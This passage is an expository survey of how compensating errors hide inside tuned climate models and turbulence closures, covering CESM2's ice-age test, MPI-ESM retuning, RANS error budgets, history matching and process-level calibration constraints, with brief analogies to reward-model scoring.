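Knutti (2008), in *Why are climate models reproducing the observed global surface warming so well?*, examined the next set of models, from the third round of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which modelling centres around the world run the same experiments. Forcing and sensitivity were again correlated, at about −0.5, and Knutti thought it unlikely that this was chance. The models also matched the observed warming, although only 7 of the 23 included the brightening effect of aerosols on clouds and only 5 included their effect on how long clouds last.

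To test the effect of including more aerosol cooling in the climate models, Knutti ran a large set of simulations with a simpler model. With an extra 0.5 W/m² of cooling, the simulated warming no longer matched observations, and with an extra 1 W/m² it fell to about half the observed warming. Restoring the match after adding 0.5 W/m² would require raising the average sensitivity by at least 2 °C, from 3.2 to 5.2 °C, which would make long-term warming much larger. The original agreement between the models and observations could therefore be partly spurious. Knutti thought it more likely that aerosols cool the planet less than most aerosol models suggested, in which case leaving out the extra cooling did little harm.

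Schwartz and colleagues had warned in 2007 that the good fit might give a false sense of the models' ability to predict. Knutti accepted that models reached the right warming for different reasons but disagreed that this was a problem. Modellers know the temperature record while they work, so the record is one of the constraints on the model and not an independent test of it. When several combinations of parameters fit the same data, those parameters will naturally be correlated across models. On this view the fit shows that a model offers a consistent explanation of the past, but it does not show that each part of the explanation is right. (The case that people caused most of the recent warming is on firmer ground, because it rests on patterns in space and time and not on the global total.)

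A correlation of −0.5 narrowed the spread of temperatures in Knutti's simulations by about 20%. The simulations also suggest that removing the correlation would not greatly widen the range of long-term projections, because greenhouse gases matter far more than aerosols by then. This is reassuring about the range across many models, but it doesn't help anyone decide which single model to trust.

Crook and Forster (2011), in *A balance between radiative forcing and climate feedback*, show why past warming is a poor guide to that choice. They split each model's warming into the parts due to forcing, to feedbacks, and to the storage and movement of heat. In an experiment that gradually doubled carbon dioxide, a Japanese model, MIROC3.2 (medium resolution), warmed by 2.01 °C and an American one, CCSM3, by 1.50 °C. But over the twentieth century, MIROC3.2 warmed least of the models analysed and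 CCSM3 warmed most, because the two included different forcings. Future warming depends much more on the strength of the feedbacks, so Crook and Forster concluded that ranking models by how well they reproduce the last century's warming can't narrow down projections for the next. Looking at regions separately did reveal faults in three models, which warmed the tropics too much and showed too little extra warming in the Arctic.

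The correlation between forcing and sensitivity has not appeared in every generation of models. Forster, Andrews and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluating adjusted forcing and model spread for historical and future scenarios*, found no significant relationship in the fifth round of CMIP. Some of those models had a large forcing and warmed more than the real climate, which suggests their developers had not adjusted aerosols to fit the temperature record. *Compensation Between Cloud Feedback and Aerosol-Cloud Interaction in CMIP6 Models* (2021) reports that, in the sixth round, models whose clouds amplified warming more also had stronger cooling from aerosols acting on clouds, and that the two effects offset each other over the historical period.

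Either deliberate tuning or shared physics could explain this. Knutti had already suggested that sensitivity and aerosol cooling might be linked because both depend on how a model represents clouds and rain. A change to one cloud formula could then alter both in ways that leave past warming about the same, so their errors could compensate even if nobody had tuned one against the other.

### An ice age exposes a fault

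The Community Earth System Model version 2 (CESM2), developed around the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, reproduced twentieth-century warming well and matched many observations better than its predecessor did, including the amount of liquid water in clouds over the Southern Ocean. But its climate sensitivity was over 5 °C, while earlier versions had ranged from 2 to 4 °C. The developers had adjusted the interaction between aerosols and clouds to match the twentieth-century temperature record, so the model's fit to that record could not show whether such a high sensitivity was realistic.

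The last ice age could be used to test the climate model CESM2 because nobody had tuned the model to it. About 21,000 years ago, ice sheets covered much of the northern continents and the air contained far less carbon dioxide. Evidence such as the chemistry of ocean sediments indicates that the planet was between 4.4 and 6.8 °C colder than before industrialisation. *Assessment of Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity of the Community Earth System Model* (2021) reported that it was more than 11 °C colder in CESM2, and concluded that the model's sensitivity, and probably its projections of future warming, were too high.

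*LGM Paleoclimate Constraints Inform Cloud Parameterizations and Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity in CESM2* (2022) describes how some of the same researchers looked for the cause. They used a coarser version of the model, which cooled by 9.0 °C after 100 simulated years. They then swapped its new cloud formulas for the older ones, one at a time and without retuning. Replacing the formulas for turbulence and low clouds barely changed the cooling, which was 8.9 °C. Replacing those for droplets and ice crystals reduced it to 6.3 °C, and replacing those for how ice crystals first form reduced it to 5.9 °C.

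The new formulas had a better physical basis, so the researchers examined them instead of going back to the old ones, which would have been easy. They found a limit on the number of ice crystals in a cloud. Earlier developers had added this limit to suit an older formula for ice formation, and no one had updated it when the formula changed. Removing the limit reduced the cooling to 6.8 °C, but it also gave the clouds over northern mid-latitudes about ten times as many ice crystals as observations suggest. Calculating the cloud processes every 75 seconds instead of every 600 corrected most of that excess and reduced the cooling to 6.4 °C.

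With these two changes and very little tuning, the repaired model has a sensitivity of 3.9 °C, compared with 5.3 °C for the standard CESM2 measured in the same way. It reproduces the roughly 1.1 °C of warming between 1850 and 2014 about as well as the original. The cooling from aerosols acting on clouds also fell, from 1.7 to 1.3 W/m². The researchers suggest that this weaker cooling may have offset the weaker warming from greenhouse gases, leaving the total almost unchanged.

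This is more direct evidence than the comparison of forcing and sensitivity across models, because the researchers measured both in one model, before and after the repair. But nobody knows the true value of either, and nobody can tell from a single global temperature from the ice age which cloud process is at fault. The repaired model also remains slightly too cold in the ice age, at about 7.3 °C once the researchers extrapolate to a settled climate. The test did show that a model could match the whole historical record with a sensitivity well above what the ice age allows.

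### Why a better component can worsen the model

In simulations of the present climate, the repaired CESM2 had a better distribution of cloud cover and a better split between liquid and ice clouds, but its rainfall error rose from 9.6% to 11.2%, and its map of how much sunlight clouds reflect matched satellite data slightly less well. A team that looked only at rainfall and reflected sunlight might have kept the fault.

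Hourdin and colleagues say that this is common when modellers introduce a better parameterization. Developers have already tuned the rest of the model around the old component, so replacing it can lower the scores, as the length repair did in the worked example. The comparison is also unfair because developers have spent years tuning the old version and have not yet tuned the new one.

The more heavily a model has been tuned, the harder it is to show the benefit of an improvement, or to find new parameter values that restore the model's earlier performance. Hourdin and colleagues warn that tuning can therefore slow progress by keeping new ideas out of a model. Weather forecasting centres have known about this problem for decades. One remedy is to give less weight to overall scores and more to tests of individual processes, so that modellers can recognise a better component even if the overall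 score gets worse for a while.

*Tuning the MPI-ESM1.2 Global Climate Model* (Mauritsen and Roeckner, 2020) describes a case in which developers kept corrections to their model. After releasing an earlier version, developers at the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg found several programming errors, some of which affected the conservation of energy and the treatment of partly cloudy cells. Correcting them roughly doubled the model's sensitivity, from 3.5 to about 7 °C, because low tropical clouds now disappeared quickly as the climate warmed. The old version had already warmed more than observed, so the corrected one was bound to match observed warming less well.

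The team retuned the model instead of restoring the errors, openly using past warming as the target. The most effective change was to make shallow clouds mix more strongly with the air around them. Some other changes that lowered the sensitivity had side effects, including sea ice that was too thin and too little rain over tropical land, and the team needed many attempts to find an acceptable compromise. The final sensitivity was about 2.8 °C, and the model matches the observed warming very well. But Mauritsen and Roeckner did not constrain the individual cloud feedbacks, which may differ from independent estimates, so the good match doesn't rule out a new set of cancelling errors.

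The modellers also calculated the effect of keeping the sensitivity at 7 °C and offsetting it with stronger aerosol cooling. In a simple model with two ocean layers, the cooling had to increase from 0.65 to about 1.5 W/m² to give the right overall warming. Even then, the simulated temperatures were too low from the 1960s to the early 2000s. Aerosol cooling grew until the 1970s and then changed little, while the forcing from greenhouse gases kept rising, so the two could not cancel throughout the century. Several of the more sensitive models in the sixth round of CMIP are too cold in the same way. Checking the timing of the warming can therefore reveal compensating errors even when the total is correct.

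Teams seldom publish the versions they abandon, so we can't easily know how often they reject a correct improvement. Mauritsen and Roeckner note that very sensitive models were rarer in the third and fifth rounds of CMIP than a simple statistical argument would predict. They think developers may have discarded some, but say nobody can tell how widespread the practice is.

Hourdin and colleagues call compensation between errors "probably unavoidable and desirable" in current models. A usable climate needs an energy balance accurate to a few tenths of a W/m², but many models save computing time by not recalculating radiation at every time step, which alone can introduce an error of several W/m². Modellers then have to adjust some parameter to offset that error. Hourdin and colleagues still recommend that modellers accept only parameter values that are also consistent with studies of the individual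 processes. The radius of 6.0 micrometres in CM3w, which gave the best match to past warming, would not meet that condition.

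## What did turbulence modellers find inside a correct total?

Suzuki and colleagues could infer that the climate model CM3 contained cancelling errors, but they couldn't measure each one because nobody knows the true value of every part of the climate. Turbulence modellers can measure each error for simple flows, by solving the full equations of fluid motion and comparing each part of a simplified model with the correct value.

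The Navier–Stokes equations describe how velocity and pressure change at every point in a fluid. A direct numerical simulation (DNS) solves them down to the smallest eddies, but this takes far too much computation for something like an aircraft wing. Engineers often need only the average flow, so they solve an averaged form of the equations instead. Xiao and Cinnella (2018), in *Quantification of Model Uncertainty in RANS Simulations*, expect engineers to keep relying mainly on these Reynolds-averaged Navier–Stokes (RANS) models for decades.

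### Why averaging leaves an unknown

The equations contain products of velocities, and the average of a product is not the product of the averages. Suppose the wind at some point blows at 8 metres per second half the time and at 12 the other half. The average speed is 10, and its square is 100. But the average of the squared speed is (64 + 144) / 2 = 104, and a model that keeps only the average speed has no way to find the missing 4. In general, if each velocity $u_i$ is a mean $U_i$ plus a fluctuation $u_i'$, then

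$$\overline{u_i u_j} = U_i U_j + \overline{u_i' u_j'}$$

The last term, apart from its sign, is the Reynolds stress. It represents the effect of the eddies on the average flow, and it has six independent components at every point. Modellers can derive exact equations for these components, but the equations contain further unknown averages, so at some point modellers have to stop deriving and supply a formula, called a closure. A closure serves the same purpose as a parameterization in a climate model.

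Many closures treat the eddies as if they made the fluid more viscous. For flow along a wall, where the mean speed $U$ rises with distance $y$ from the wall, this gives

$$-\overline{u'v'} = \nu_t \frac{dU}{dy}, \qquad \nu_t = C_\mu \frac{k^2}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $\nu_t$ is the eddy viscosity, $k$ is the kinetic energy of the fluctuations and $\varepsilon$ is the rate at which that energy turns into heat. Two more equations, with four more coefficients, predict $k$ and $\varepsilon$ and complete the k–ε model. The k–ω model is similar but replaces $\varepsilon$ with $\omega$, which is proportional to $\varepsilon/k$.

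### Fitting the coefficients

Modellers usually fit the coefficients to a few simple flows. Edeling, Cinnella and Dwight (2014) list the standard ones: turbulence that is the same everywhere and in every direction, layers of fluid sliding past each other away from any wall, and the boundary layer on a flat plate. (A boundary layer is the thin layer of slower fluid next to a surface.)

Each flow determines one coefficient or one relation between several. When nothing produces turbulence, for example, its energy $k$ decays with time as $t^{-n}$, and the model's equations then require $C_{\varepsilon 2} = (n+1)/n$. According to Xiao and Cinnella, most experiments agree with $n = 1.3$, which gives $C_{\varepsilon 2} = 1.77$, but the standard value is 1.92. $C_\mu$ comes from flows in which turbulence gains energy as fast as it loses it. The shear stress in these flows is about 0.30 times $k$,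 so $C_\mu = 0.30^2 = 0.09$.

The simple flows don't all imply the same coefficients. In a flow with uniform shear, the ratio of energy gained to energy lost should be $(C_{\varepsilon 2} - 1)/(C_{\varepsilon 1} - 1)$. Experiments put it between 1.33 and 1.75, with a mean of about 1.47, but the standard coefficients give 2.09. Raising $C_{\varepsilon 1}$ from 1.44 to 1.63 would correct the ratio. But it would also lower the von Kármán constant, which describes how the mean speed rises with distance from a wall, from 0.43 to about 0.34, and the accepted value is 0.41. A modeller could restore the constant by raising a third coefficient, $\sigma_\varepsilon$, from 1.3 to about 1.9. The standard values are therefore a compromise between flows rather than true measurements.

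### Four layers of error

Duraisamy, Iaccarino and Xiao (2019), in *Turbulence Modeling in the Age of Data*, divide the assumptions behind a closure into four layers, each of which can introduce error:

1. Averaging throws information away. Infinitely many momentary flows share the same average and may develop differently, and no closure can recover the difference.
2. The modeller decides what the Reynolds stress depends on, such as the local gradient of the mean velocity.
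3. The modeller chooses specific equations, such as those for $k$ and $\varepsilon$.
4. The modeller sets the coefficients.

They write the finished closure as $\mathcal{M}(\mathbf{w}; \mathcal{P}(\mathbf{w}); \mathbf{c})$, where $\mathbf{w}$ stands for the variables from the second layer, $\mathcal{P}$ for the equations from the third and $\mathbf{c}$ for the coefficients. Tuning changes only $\mathbf{c}$. Errors from the first three layers are structural, because they remain whatever the coefficients are.

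A modeller doing what Duraisamy and colleagues call naive calibration picks an experiment similar to the flow of interest, assumes that the coefficients are the main source of error, and adjusts them to match the experiment. They say this has produced many variants of the same models, whose predictive ability is hard to assess. If the assumption is wrong, the coefficients will absorb structural errors, as the formatting weight did in the earlier worked example.

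### Coefficients that change from flow to flow

If wrong coefficients were the only problem, a single correct set would fit every flow. *Bayesian estimates of parameter variability in the k-e turbulence model* (2014), by Edeling, Cinnella and colleagues, tests this by fitting one version of the k–ε model separately to 13 flat-plate boundary layers in which the pressure changed along the plate in different ways. Bayesian calibration starts with a plausible range for each coefficient and uses the data to work out how probable each combination is, so it gives a distribution, not just a best value.

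The most probable coefficients differed significantly between the 13 flows, although all were flat-plate boundary layers. The fit also included a correction factor for structural error, which was much larger for some flows than for others. This means that adjusting the coefficients had not been enough to match the data. Xiao and Cinnella conclude from this work that no universal values exist. The coefficients change with the dataset because they compensate for the closure's simplifying assumptions, and values fitted to one boundary layer are generally not valid for another.

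This is indirect evidence of compensating errors. It shows that something other than the coefficients is wrong, but not which assumption is wrong. It also means a good fit is weak evidence that a coefficient is right. Xiao and Cinnella warn that the physically true value of a coefficient may even fit the data worse than a false one.

Tuning can't absorb all structural error, either. Xiao and Cinnella describe an early study by Turgeon and colleagues of flow over a flat plate and over a backward-facing step, where the flow separates from the surface and leaves a region of recirculating fluid. Varying the k–ε coefficients over assumed ranges could not account for the gap between predictions and measurements. Eidi and Dwight calibrated a model of vibrations caused by flow and also attributed most of the remaining mismatch to the model's structure.

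A more sophisticated closure isn't always better. In another comparison that Xiao and Cinnella review, Edeling and colleagues calculated how probable each of five closures was, given data from 13 boundary layers. None was consistently the most probable, not even the most elaborate, and the simplest did rather well over a wide range of flows once calibrated.

Some evidence is more favourable to tuning. *turbo-RANS* (McConkey, Kalia and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of aircraft wing sections near the speed of sound, in which calibrated coefficients also improved predictions for cases outside the calibration data. It also cites a hypothesis by Ray and colleagues that, for many flows, structural errors may be much smaller than errors from badly chosen coefficients. The amount of error that tuning can safely fix therefore seems to depend on the closure and the flow.

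Separating the two kinds of error is possible but difficult. *Learning Turbulence Closures with Physics-Informed Neural Networks for the Rayleigh-Taylor Transition* (2026) added correction terms, learned by a neural network, to a RANS model while fitting the model's coefficients. Training penalised large corrections. If the penalty was too weak, the corrections absorbed almost all of the mismatch. With a suitable penalty, they were active only while the flow was becoming turbulent, the stage that the model's equations fail to describe. The corrected model is not usable in practice, so the method can diagnose structural error but cannot yet repair it.

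### Wrong inputs and a better viscosity

Klemmer and Mueller (2021), in *Implied models approach for turbulence model form physics-based uncertainty quantification*, found compensating errors inside the eddy viscosity. They compared the k–ε and k–ω models with a DNS of channel flow between two flat walls. Both models underestimate the turbulent energy $k$ and overestimate the dissipation $\varepsilon$, and together these errors give a more accurate eddy viscosity.

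The formula divides $k^2$ by $\varepsilon$, so a low $k$ and a high $\varepsilon$ both reduce the viscosity. Together they offset a third error, in the closure formula, which would give too high a viscosity if $k$ and $\varepsilon$ were correct. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true values are $k = 4$ and $\varepsilon = 1$ and the right viscosity is 0.72. The formula gives $0.09 \times 16 / 1 = 1.44$, twice the right answer. With $k = 3.2$ and $\varepsilon = 1.28$, it gives $0.09 \times 10.24 / 1.28 = 0.72$. In this example, a modeller who corrected the equations for $k$ and $\varepsilon$ but left the formula alone would double the viscosity.

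Klemmer and Mueller traced the cancellation by deriving an equation for the error in the Reynolds stress, which shows where that error arises and how it moves through the flow. They first evaluated it by putting correct values from the DNS into each model's equations. Both models did badly, and k–ω did much worse, with one of the main error terms an order of magnitude larger than with the exact equations. They then used the values each model produces when it runs on its own. The large error term disappeared, and k–ω predicted the mean velocity and shear stress better than k–ε did, "despite being fundamentally less correct".

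The ranking of the two models therefore depends on whether one tests the parts or the total, as it did for the three versions of CM3. Here, though, the researchers could check the individual equations against a reference. They attribute the advantage of k–ω to stronger error cancellation, and say that modellers tune the equations for $k$, $\varepsilon$ and $\omega$ to offset the error in the closure formula rather than to represent the physical quantities faithfully.

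Some cancellation may be unavoidable in models of this kind. They assume that energy dissipates equally in all directions, which is never true right beside a wall, so Klemmer and Mueller argue that the models can be accurate there only if another error compensates. The results come from channel flow and standard versions of the models, without the corrections that engineers often add near walls. The errors would probably be different in other flows. Klemmer and Mueller end by asking whether a good model should be physically sound or need only predict well, even by luck.

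### An error budget for skin friction

*Integral analysis based diagnostics of turbulence model errors in skin friction* (Nair, Wadhai and colleagues, 2026) provides the most complete measurement. Skin friction is the drag of a fluid along a surface, and engineers express it as a coefficient, $C_f$. Modellers have long judged closures by this coefficient, much as reward models are judged by label accuracy, and most closures built with machine learning have relied on it for validation.

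Nair and colleagues use an exact equation that splits $C_f/2$ into five physical contributions. If $C_i$ is the $i$th contribution, the error in the total is the sum of the errors in the parts:

$$\frac{C_f^{\text{model}}}{2} - \frac{C_f^{\text{ref}}}{2} = \sum_i \left( C_i^{\text{model}} - C_i^{\text{ref}} \right)$$

This is the same algebra as the margin error of a reward model, except that here a high-fidelity simulation supplies a reference value for every term on the right-hand side.

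They tested five closures, which add different numbers of equations to the averaged flow equations: Spalart–Allmaras (one), k–ε and k–ω SST (two each), v²–f (four) and SSG–LRR (seven). SSG–LRR models the Reynolds stress components directly instead of using an eddy viscosity. The first test was a flat plate, with a DNS as the reference. The table gives the contributions for SSG–LRR as shares of its own total, along with the errors all five closures had in common.

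| Contribution | What it represents | Share of the total in SSG–LRR | Error in the five closures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laminar friction | Drag that would remain without turbulence | Under 5% | Negligible |
| Turbulent torque | Eddies carrying fast fluid towards the wall | About 120–125% | Too high |
| Mean flux | The boundary layer thickening and carrying momentum away from the wall | About −25% | Too low |
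| Pressure gradient | Pressure speeding up or slowing down the flow | Negligible | Negligible |
| Other departures | Effects that boundary-layer theory leaves out | Negligible | Negligible |

(Nair and colleagues state only that the torque exceeds the total. The range of 120–125% is what remains once the other shares are subtracted from 100%.)

All five closures gave a total within about 5% of the reference, but individual contributions were off by as much as 25% of the reference total. Every closure overestimated the turbulent torque, and an error of the opposite sign in the mean flux cancelled most of the excess.

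The flat plate is also one of the simple flows modellers use to fit coefficients, so tuning should produce a good total there. Nair and colleagues did not test whether tuning caused the cancellation, but they did apply the same closures to a flow much less like the usual calibration cases.

### The same closures behind a hill

The second test was a three-dimensional hill, turned at 30 degrees to the oncoming flow. A DNS would have required too much computation, so the reference was a wall-resolved large-eddy simulation, which calculates all but the smallest eddies, on a grid of 58.3 million points. The analysis covers only the flat surface around the hill, because the hill's curvature makes the contributions hard to define on the hill itself.

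A conventional comparison would have shown that all five closures reproduced the general pattern of friction (high values on the windward face, a sharp drop behind the hill and a gradual recovery) but overestimated friction in most of the wake. The error budget shows how much larger the errors in the parts were. Nair and colleagues examined three points on the centreline and expressed each error as a multiple of the local reference value of $C_f/2$.

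Four hill heights upstream of the centre, most closures had errors in individual contributions that were one to four times the total. The mean-flux error in Spalart–Allmaras was about ten times the total. Four hill heights downstream, the mean-flux error in SSG–LRR reached fifteen times the total, but an opposite error in the turbulent torque offset most of it, so $C_f$ was still reasonable. Ten hill heights downstream, the same two errors cancelled to varying degrees in all five closures. The k–ε model's pressure contribution was also too low there, and its other departures were too high.

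Nair and colleagues conclude that the cancellation seen on the flat plate largely disappears where the flow separates. This fits the results for k–ω SST, Spalart–Allmaras and k–ε just behind the hill, but SSG–LRR still had strong cancellation there, and several closures had already lost much of theirs upstream of the hill. A new flow changes the size of each error, and sometimes which errors matter, so the errors may still cancel in one place but not in another.

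The errors in k–ω SST did not cancel just behind the hill. The closure overestimated turbulent torque in the wake, as it had on the plate, but just behind the hill its pressure contribution was too low by more than the excess torque, so it underestimated friction there. The pressure error had been negligible on the flat plate, where the pressure barely changes, so more flat-plate data would not have exposed it. SSG–LRR, the most elaborate of the five closures, had the least accurate total over most of the area around the hill.

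The pattern of large, opposite errors is more reliable than any one of these multiples. Friction is low just upstream of the hill and behind it, so even a moderate error there can be many times the local value. The method is also very sensitive to noise. When Nair and colleagues added random errors of 0.1% of the flow speed to a flat-plate solution, the contributions changed substantially. Mean velocities in a DNS are typically uncertain by about that much. The flat-plate reference was well converged, but the averages around the hill were noisier.

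The budget also depends on how one divides the total. One effect of sideways flow can count either as a pressure contribution or as a departure from boundary-layer theory. Nair and colleagues tried both and found that some values near the hill changed but the overall pattern did not. Anyone who split a reward model's score into attributes would face the same choice, without an exact equation to guide them.

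Nair and colleagues warn that correcting one contribution alone may make the total worse, as removing the length error did in the worked example. They did not test this by repairing a closure. Such a correction would look like a mistake if judged by skin friction alone, but the budget would show that one of the large errors was gone.

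## How do these fields tune a model without hiding its errors?

Climate modellers rarely have reference values like those Nair and colleagues used to draw up an error budget for skin friction, but they can tune their models in ways that make hidden errors that cancel each other less likely or easier to find.

### The best fit can have the wrong parameters

Paul and Proistosescu (2026), in *Optimizing Objective Model Calibration Approaches using Single Column Models*, tested tuning in a case where they knew the right answer. They used a single-column model, which simulates one vertical column of air (here over the US Southern Great Plains) with the same cloud formulas as a full climate model but far less computation. They ran it with its standard parameter values and treated the output as observations, then ran it with 500 other combinations of 31 parameters and looked for the closest match.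 Because the same model had produced the observations, it had no structural error, and a perfect set of parameters existed.

The best run reproduced the average cloud profile almost exactly, with a typical error of about 0.01 in cloud fraction. But most of its parameters were far from the true values, and the two or three that were right differed between experiments. For radiation, a statistical stand-in for the model gave a nearly perfect match with parameters that were off by about 0.4, with each parameter's range scaled to 1. A random guess would typically be off by 0.29 to 0.58, depending on the true value, so the match was very little evidence of the parameters' true values. Longer records didn't help, and neither did following the clouds through time instead of averaging them.

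Climate scientists call this equifinality, meaning that many combinations of parameters give nearly the same output. It doesn't always involve cancelling errors, because some of the 31 parameters can be wrong and barely affect the output.

A Bayesian method, like the one Edeling and colleagues applied to turbulence, did better. The middle values of its distributions were off by only 0.1 to 0.2, though that figure covers only the nine most influential parameters, so the comparison favors the method. More worryingly, for the parameter that sets how much extra warmth rising air starts with, the method gave a narrow range far from the true value, possibly because other parameters were compensating.

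### History matching

History matching doesn't look for a best fit. It rules out parameter values that clearly fail and keeps all the others. Vernon, Goldstein and Bower used it in 2010 on a model of galaxy formation, and climate modellers later adopted it. Coulon-Decorzens, Hourdin and Villefranque, in *Investigating cloud–radiation error compensations stemming from climate model calibration*, a manuscript submitted to a journal, describe the procedure:

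1. Choose several metrics, such as the sunlight that clouds reflect at a given hour. Give each one a target value $r_i$ and a tolerance $T_i$, which is the error the modeller is willing to accept.
2. Run the model at parameter values spread across their allowed ranges, typically with ten runs per parameter.
3. For each metric, fit an emulator to these runs. An emulator is a cheap statistical formula that predicts the metric for untried parameter values $\lambda$. It gives a prediction $\mu_i(\lambda)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma_i(\lambda)$.
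4. Use the emulators to calculate the implausibility of a very large number of parameter values:

$$I(\lambda) = \max_i \frac{|r_i - \mu_i(\lambda)|}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2(\lambda) + T_i^2}}$$

5. Rule out every $\lambda$ whose implausibility exceeds a threshold, usually between 2 and 3.
6. Run the model again at values sampled from what is left, fit new emulators, and repeat until the remaining region stops shrinking.

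Suppose the target for reflected sunlight is 100 W/m², the tolerance is 3.5, and the emulator predicts 112 with an uncertainty of 5. The implausibility is $12/\sqrt{25 + 12.25}$, or about 2.0, which is below the threshold of 3, so the parameter values are kept for now. If the next round of runs leaves the prediction at 112 but reduces its uncertainty to 1, the implausibility rises to 3.3 and the values are ruled out. The method therefore avoids rejecting a good model just because the emulator is imprecise.

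Modellers call what remains the "not ruled out yet" space. It may still contain models whose errors cancel. In the earlier example with length and formatting, history matching would keep all weights of the form $(1, a, -a)$, because they all give the correct lead on every benchmark pair. These include the true weights, $(1, 0, 0)$, and the flawed ones, $(1, 2, -2)$. An optimiser could return either without showing that the other exists. A modeller who sees the whole set knows that the data don't determine the length weight, and can look for a test that would.

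The formula uses the largest error, not the average, so an excellent match on one metric can't make up for a serious failure on another. Sometimes no parameter values pass, which means the structural error is larger than the tolerance and the equations need improving. An optimiser would still have returned its best fit. In slides on the French climate model CNRM-CM6-1, Roehrig says that modellers who tune by hand, one or two parameters at a time, often question the model's physics but can't easily tell a real structural limit from poor calibration.

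The result depends on the tolerances, though, which modellers have to choose partly by judgement. If they are too generous, bad models pass, and if they are too strict, a usable model seems to have structural flaws that tuning can't fix.

### Tuning in stages

When cloud parameters are tuned directly against the planet's energy balance, their values can easily compensate for errors elsewhere in the model. *Process-Based Climate Model Development Harnessing Machine Learning* (Couvreux, Hourdin and colleagues, 2021) and a sequel led by Hourdin the same year proposed tuning the parameters in two stages.

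In the first stage, modellers run a single column of the climate model and compare its low clouds with large-eddy simulations of a few typical situations. These simulations cover a small area at a resolution of a few tens of metres, so they can calculate the motions that the climate model has to approximate. The modellers then use history matching to rule out parameter values that give unacceptable clouds. In the second stage, they tune the full climate model to global observations using only the remaining values, so they can't balance its energy budget with unrealistic low clouds.

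The first stage doesn't always produce parameter values that match physical measurements. In the third paper of the series, Villefranque (2021) tuned a radiation scheme whose parameters describe cloud shape, using simulations that tracked virtual photons through detailed cloud fields. The tuned parameters worked better than values measured from those clouds. Xiao and Cinnella warned that the same can happen with turbulence coefficients. Such tuned values partly compensate for simplifications in the scheme, so they may not be safe to use in another.

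### Extra cloud to replace missing light

Coulon-Decorzens and colleagues deliberately created a structural error, ignoring sunlight that passes through the sides of clouds, and watched tuning compensate for it. When the sun is overhead, some light leaks out through the sides and reaches the ground, so clouds reflect less than a simple vertical calculation suggests. When the sun is low, it lights up the sides, so clouds reflect more. Ignoring these three-dimensional effects makes small cumulus clouds reflect about 10 W/m² too much under a high sun and 10 W/m² too little under a low one. The two errors cancel when the sun is 40 to 50 degrees from overhead.

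The researchers used two versions of a radiation scheme, one with three-dimensional effects (3D) and one without (1D). They first gave both versions the correct clouds from large-eddy simulations and tuned only the settings that describe cloud geometry. With a tolerance of 3.5 W/m², no settings of the 1D scheme could match the true reflected sunlight, so the researchers had to raise the tolerance to 9 W/m². The 3D scheme did match, but its best settings stacked the cloud layers too neatly, so the clouds covered too little of the sky. Coulon-Decorzens and colleagues think this may be a case of errors cancelling inside the scheme. They also point out that such settings may have meaning only within their own scheme, in which case they need not agree with the real cloud cover. They then found a compromise that worked acceptably in both versions.

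In the main experiment, they fixed the radiation settings and let the clouds change, tuning 13 cloud and convection parameters in a single-column model over 30 rounds of 130 runs each. The targets were the true amounts of reflected sunlight in four scenes, two over land and two over tropical ocean, with the sun 0, 44 and 77 degrees from overhead. The targets didn't include any properties of the clouds, so the researchers could check the clouds separately. The table gives average errors for the best run in each experiment. Cloud fraction here means the share of the area that is cloudy in the cloudiest layer.

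| Radiation scheme | Cloud-geometry settings | Target | Error in target sunlight (W/m²) | Error in cloud fraction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D | Best for 3D | Three sun angles | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 1D | Best for 3D | Three sun angles | 8.3 | 9.4 |
| 3D | Compromise | Three sun angles | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| 1D | Compromise | Three sun angles | 8.3 | 8.4 |
| 1D | Best for 1D | Three sun angles | 7.4 | 7.2 |
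| 3D | Compromise | Average over angles | 0.3 | 3.7 |
| 1D | Compromise | Average over angles | 0.8 | 4.8 |

The true cloud fraction averages 6.4% over the four scenes, so an excess of 9.4 points more than doubles it. This extra cloud still compensated for only part of the radiation error. In one of the land scenes, the 1D scheme with the correct clouds reflected 20.5 W/m² too little under the low sun. Adding cloud reduced that shortfall but also made the scene too bright under the high sun. The tuning stopped where the two errors were about equal, at 15 W/m² too little and 15 W/m² too much, because it scored each run by its largest error.

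Some of the excess cloud came from running the 1D scheme with settings meant for the 3D one. With the 1D scheme's own best settings, the cloud error was smaller but still 7.2 points, so missing physics seems to account for much of it.

The researchers then changed the target to the average over eight sun angles. The three-dimensional effects mostly cancel in this average, so the 1D scheme no longer needed extra cloud, and the clouds developed in nearly the same way with both schemes. The 1D scheme still had a radiation error, and under the low sun it was now even further below the true value. But the error stayed in the radiation scheme, where a modeller could find it by looking at individual angles, and no longer distorted the clouds.

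This suggests that more detailed targets are not always safer. The detailed target exposed the structural error, but tuning to it spread the error to a part of the model that had been working. It was better to tune to the average and use the individual angles to check the result. Averaging works here only because the error changes sign as the sun moves. At high latitudes the sun is always fairly low, so a model tuned to observations there might still end up with too much cloud.

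In a full climate model, many more processes could compensate for a radiation error, so the size of the effect may be quite different. Staged tuning would have ruled out the excess cloud, but Coulon-Decorzens and colleagues warn that another part of the model might then compensate instead.

### Measuring the process itself

Modellers can also add targets for processes inside the model. In *Towards Resolving Equifinality in Aerosol-Cloud Radiative Forcing Through Process-Level Constraints*, Stanford, Mahfouz and colleagues (2026) tested how far into those processes the targets need to reach. They varied two parameters in an American climate model, E3SM. One controls how readily cloud droplets merge into the first drizzle drops, the process Golaz and colleagues had adjusted in CM3. The other controls how quickly drizzle drops grow by collecting more droplets. As in the single-column test, the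 "observations" came from the model itself, run with standard settings.

Matching only the planet's radiation left a continuous range of acceptable parameter combinations, from rare but heavy rain to frequent but light rain. All of these gave clouds of the right brightness, but they produced different estimates of how strongly pollution cools the planet by changing clouds. The estimates formed two clusters, one around the correct value of −0.78 W/m² and a false one around −0.95 W/m². The clouds in the false cluster were thin and fragile in the cleaner air before industrialisation, so adding pollution changed them too much.

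Adding a target for the amount of liquid water in clouds removed the false cluster when the assumed uncertainty in that measurement was 5% or 20%, but not when it was 50%. Adding the rates of the two rain processes removed it at all three levels of uncertainty. The rates alone would not have been enough, because very efficient rain formation uses up the cloud water and brings the total rates back to normal. Modellers therefore needed the total, the state of the clouds and the process rates together.

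Satellites can't measure these rates routinely. Stanford and colleagues also tried three things that satellites can observe: how much rain falls, how often clouds produce rain, and how often that rain is heavy. All three together still left the false cluster in place when their uncertainties were 20% or more. Each one results from several processes, so errors can cancel within it too.

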